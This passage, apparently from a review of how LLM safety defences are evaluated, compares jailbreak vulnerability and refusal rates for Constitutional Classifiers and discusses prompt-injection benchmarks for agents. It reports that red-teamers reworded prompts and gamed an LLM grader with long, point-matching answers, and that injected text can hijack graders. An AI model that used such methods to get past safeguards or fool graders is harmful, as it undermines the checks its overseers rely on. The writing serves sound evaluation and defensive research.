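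Sharma and colleagues also provide a clear example of how much the choice of prompts matters. They gave a random sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, and it produced a harmful answer to only 16% of them. The testers had probably reworded many questions until little harm was left in them. A model with ordinary safety training had an attack success rate of 14% on this sample, which looks fairly safe. For the automated test, they removed prompts that failed on a model without safety training, and the rate for a model with ordinary safety training was 86%. (The automated test also required less detail for an answer to count as harmful.)

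In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the safeguard. They mostly set the thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, then measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a jailbreak that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

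| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest vulnerability rate and uses by far the least compute, but two other versions refuse less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Their own test of the previous generation gives 0.073%, which is a much closer comparison.

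The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the production version and the previous generation were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the production version would occur about 15% of the time. An "attempt" is one query, so a tester who splits the same work into more queries lowers the rate. The rewards and questions changed between versions. The refusal rates are probably more reliable, although some refused conversations may have been real attempts to cause harm.

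### Where the comparison with image classifiers breaks down

An image classifier should ideally label an attacked image of a frog as "frog" rather than reject it, so the evaluator must decide how much to penalise a rejection. No such decision is needed when a chat model refuses a harmful request, because refusal is the correct output. But a model that refuses everything also gets full marks on harmful requests, and only a separate set of harmless requests can reveal this problem. *StepGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's actions before they run, uses benchmarks of both kinds. AgentHarm contains malicious tasks that the agent should refuse, while the user's tasks in *AgentDojo* are legitimate, so refusing one is a failure.

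Some instructions in outside data are legitimate. If a user asks an agent to follow the set-up guide on a web page, the agent has to obey text that a stranger wrote. *StepGuard* also uses AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence that ignores all such text will fail some useful tasks.

Text also has no perturbation budget to keep the right answer the same, so a reworded question may no longer be harmful. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the safeguard may still not get a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks.

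Evaluators often use another language model as the grader because a good answer can take many forms, but graders make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. The most successful testers mainly exploited this grading, for example with very long answers that matched many points but gave little help. In an agent test, an injected instruction might hijack the grader, so Debenedetti and colleagues use fixed programs that check what the agent changed, such as whether it sent an email.

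*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses a grader that is also one of the language models under test as agents. To check for bias, it compares the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of other models, with ratings by people who had not seen the grader's verdicts, and with a measure that uses no language model. Other evaluators could run a smaller check by having people read a random sample from each outcome, including refusals and failed tasks.
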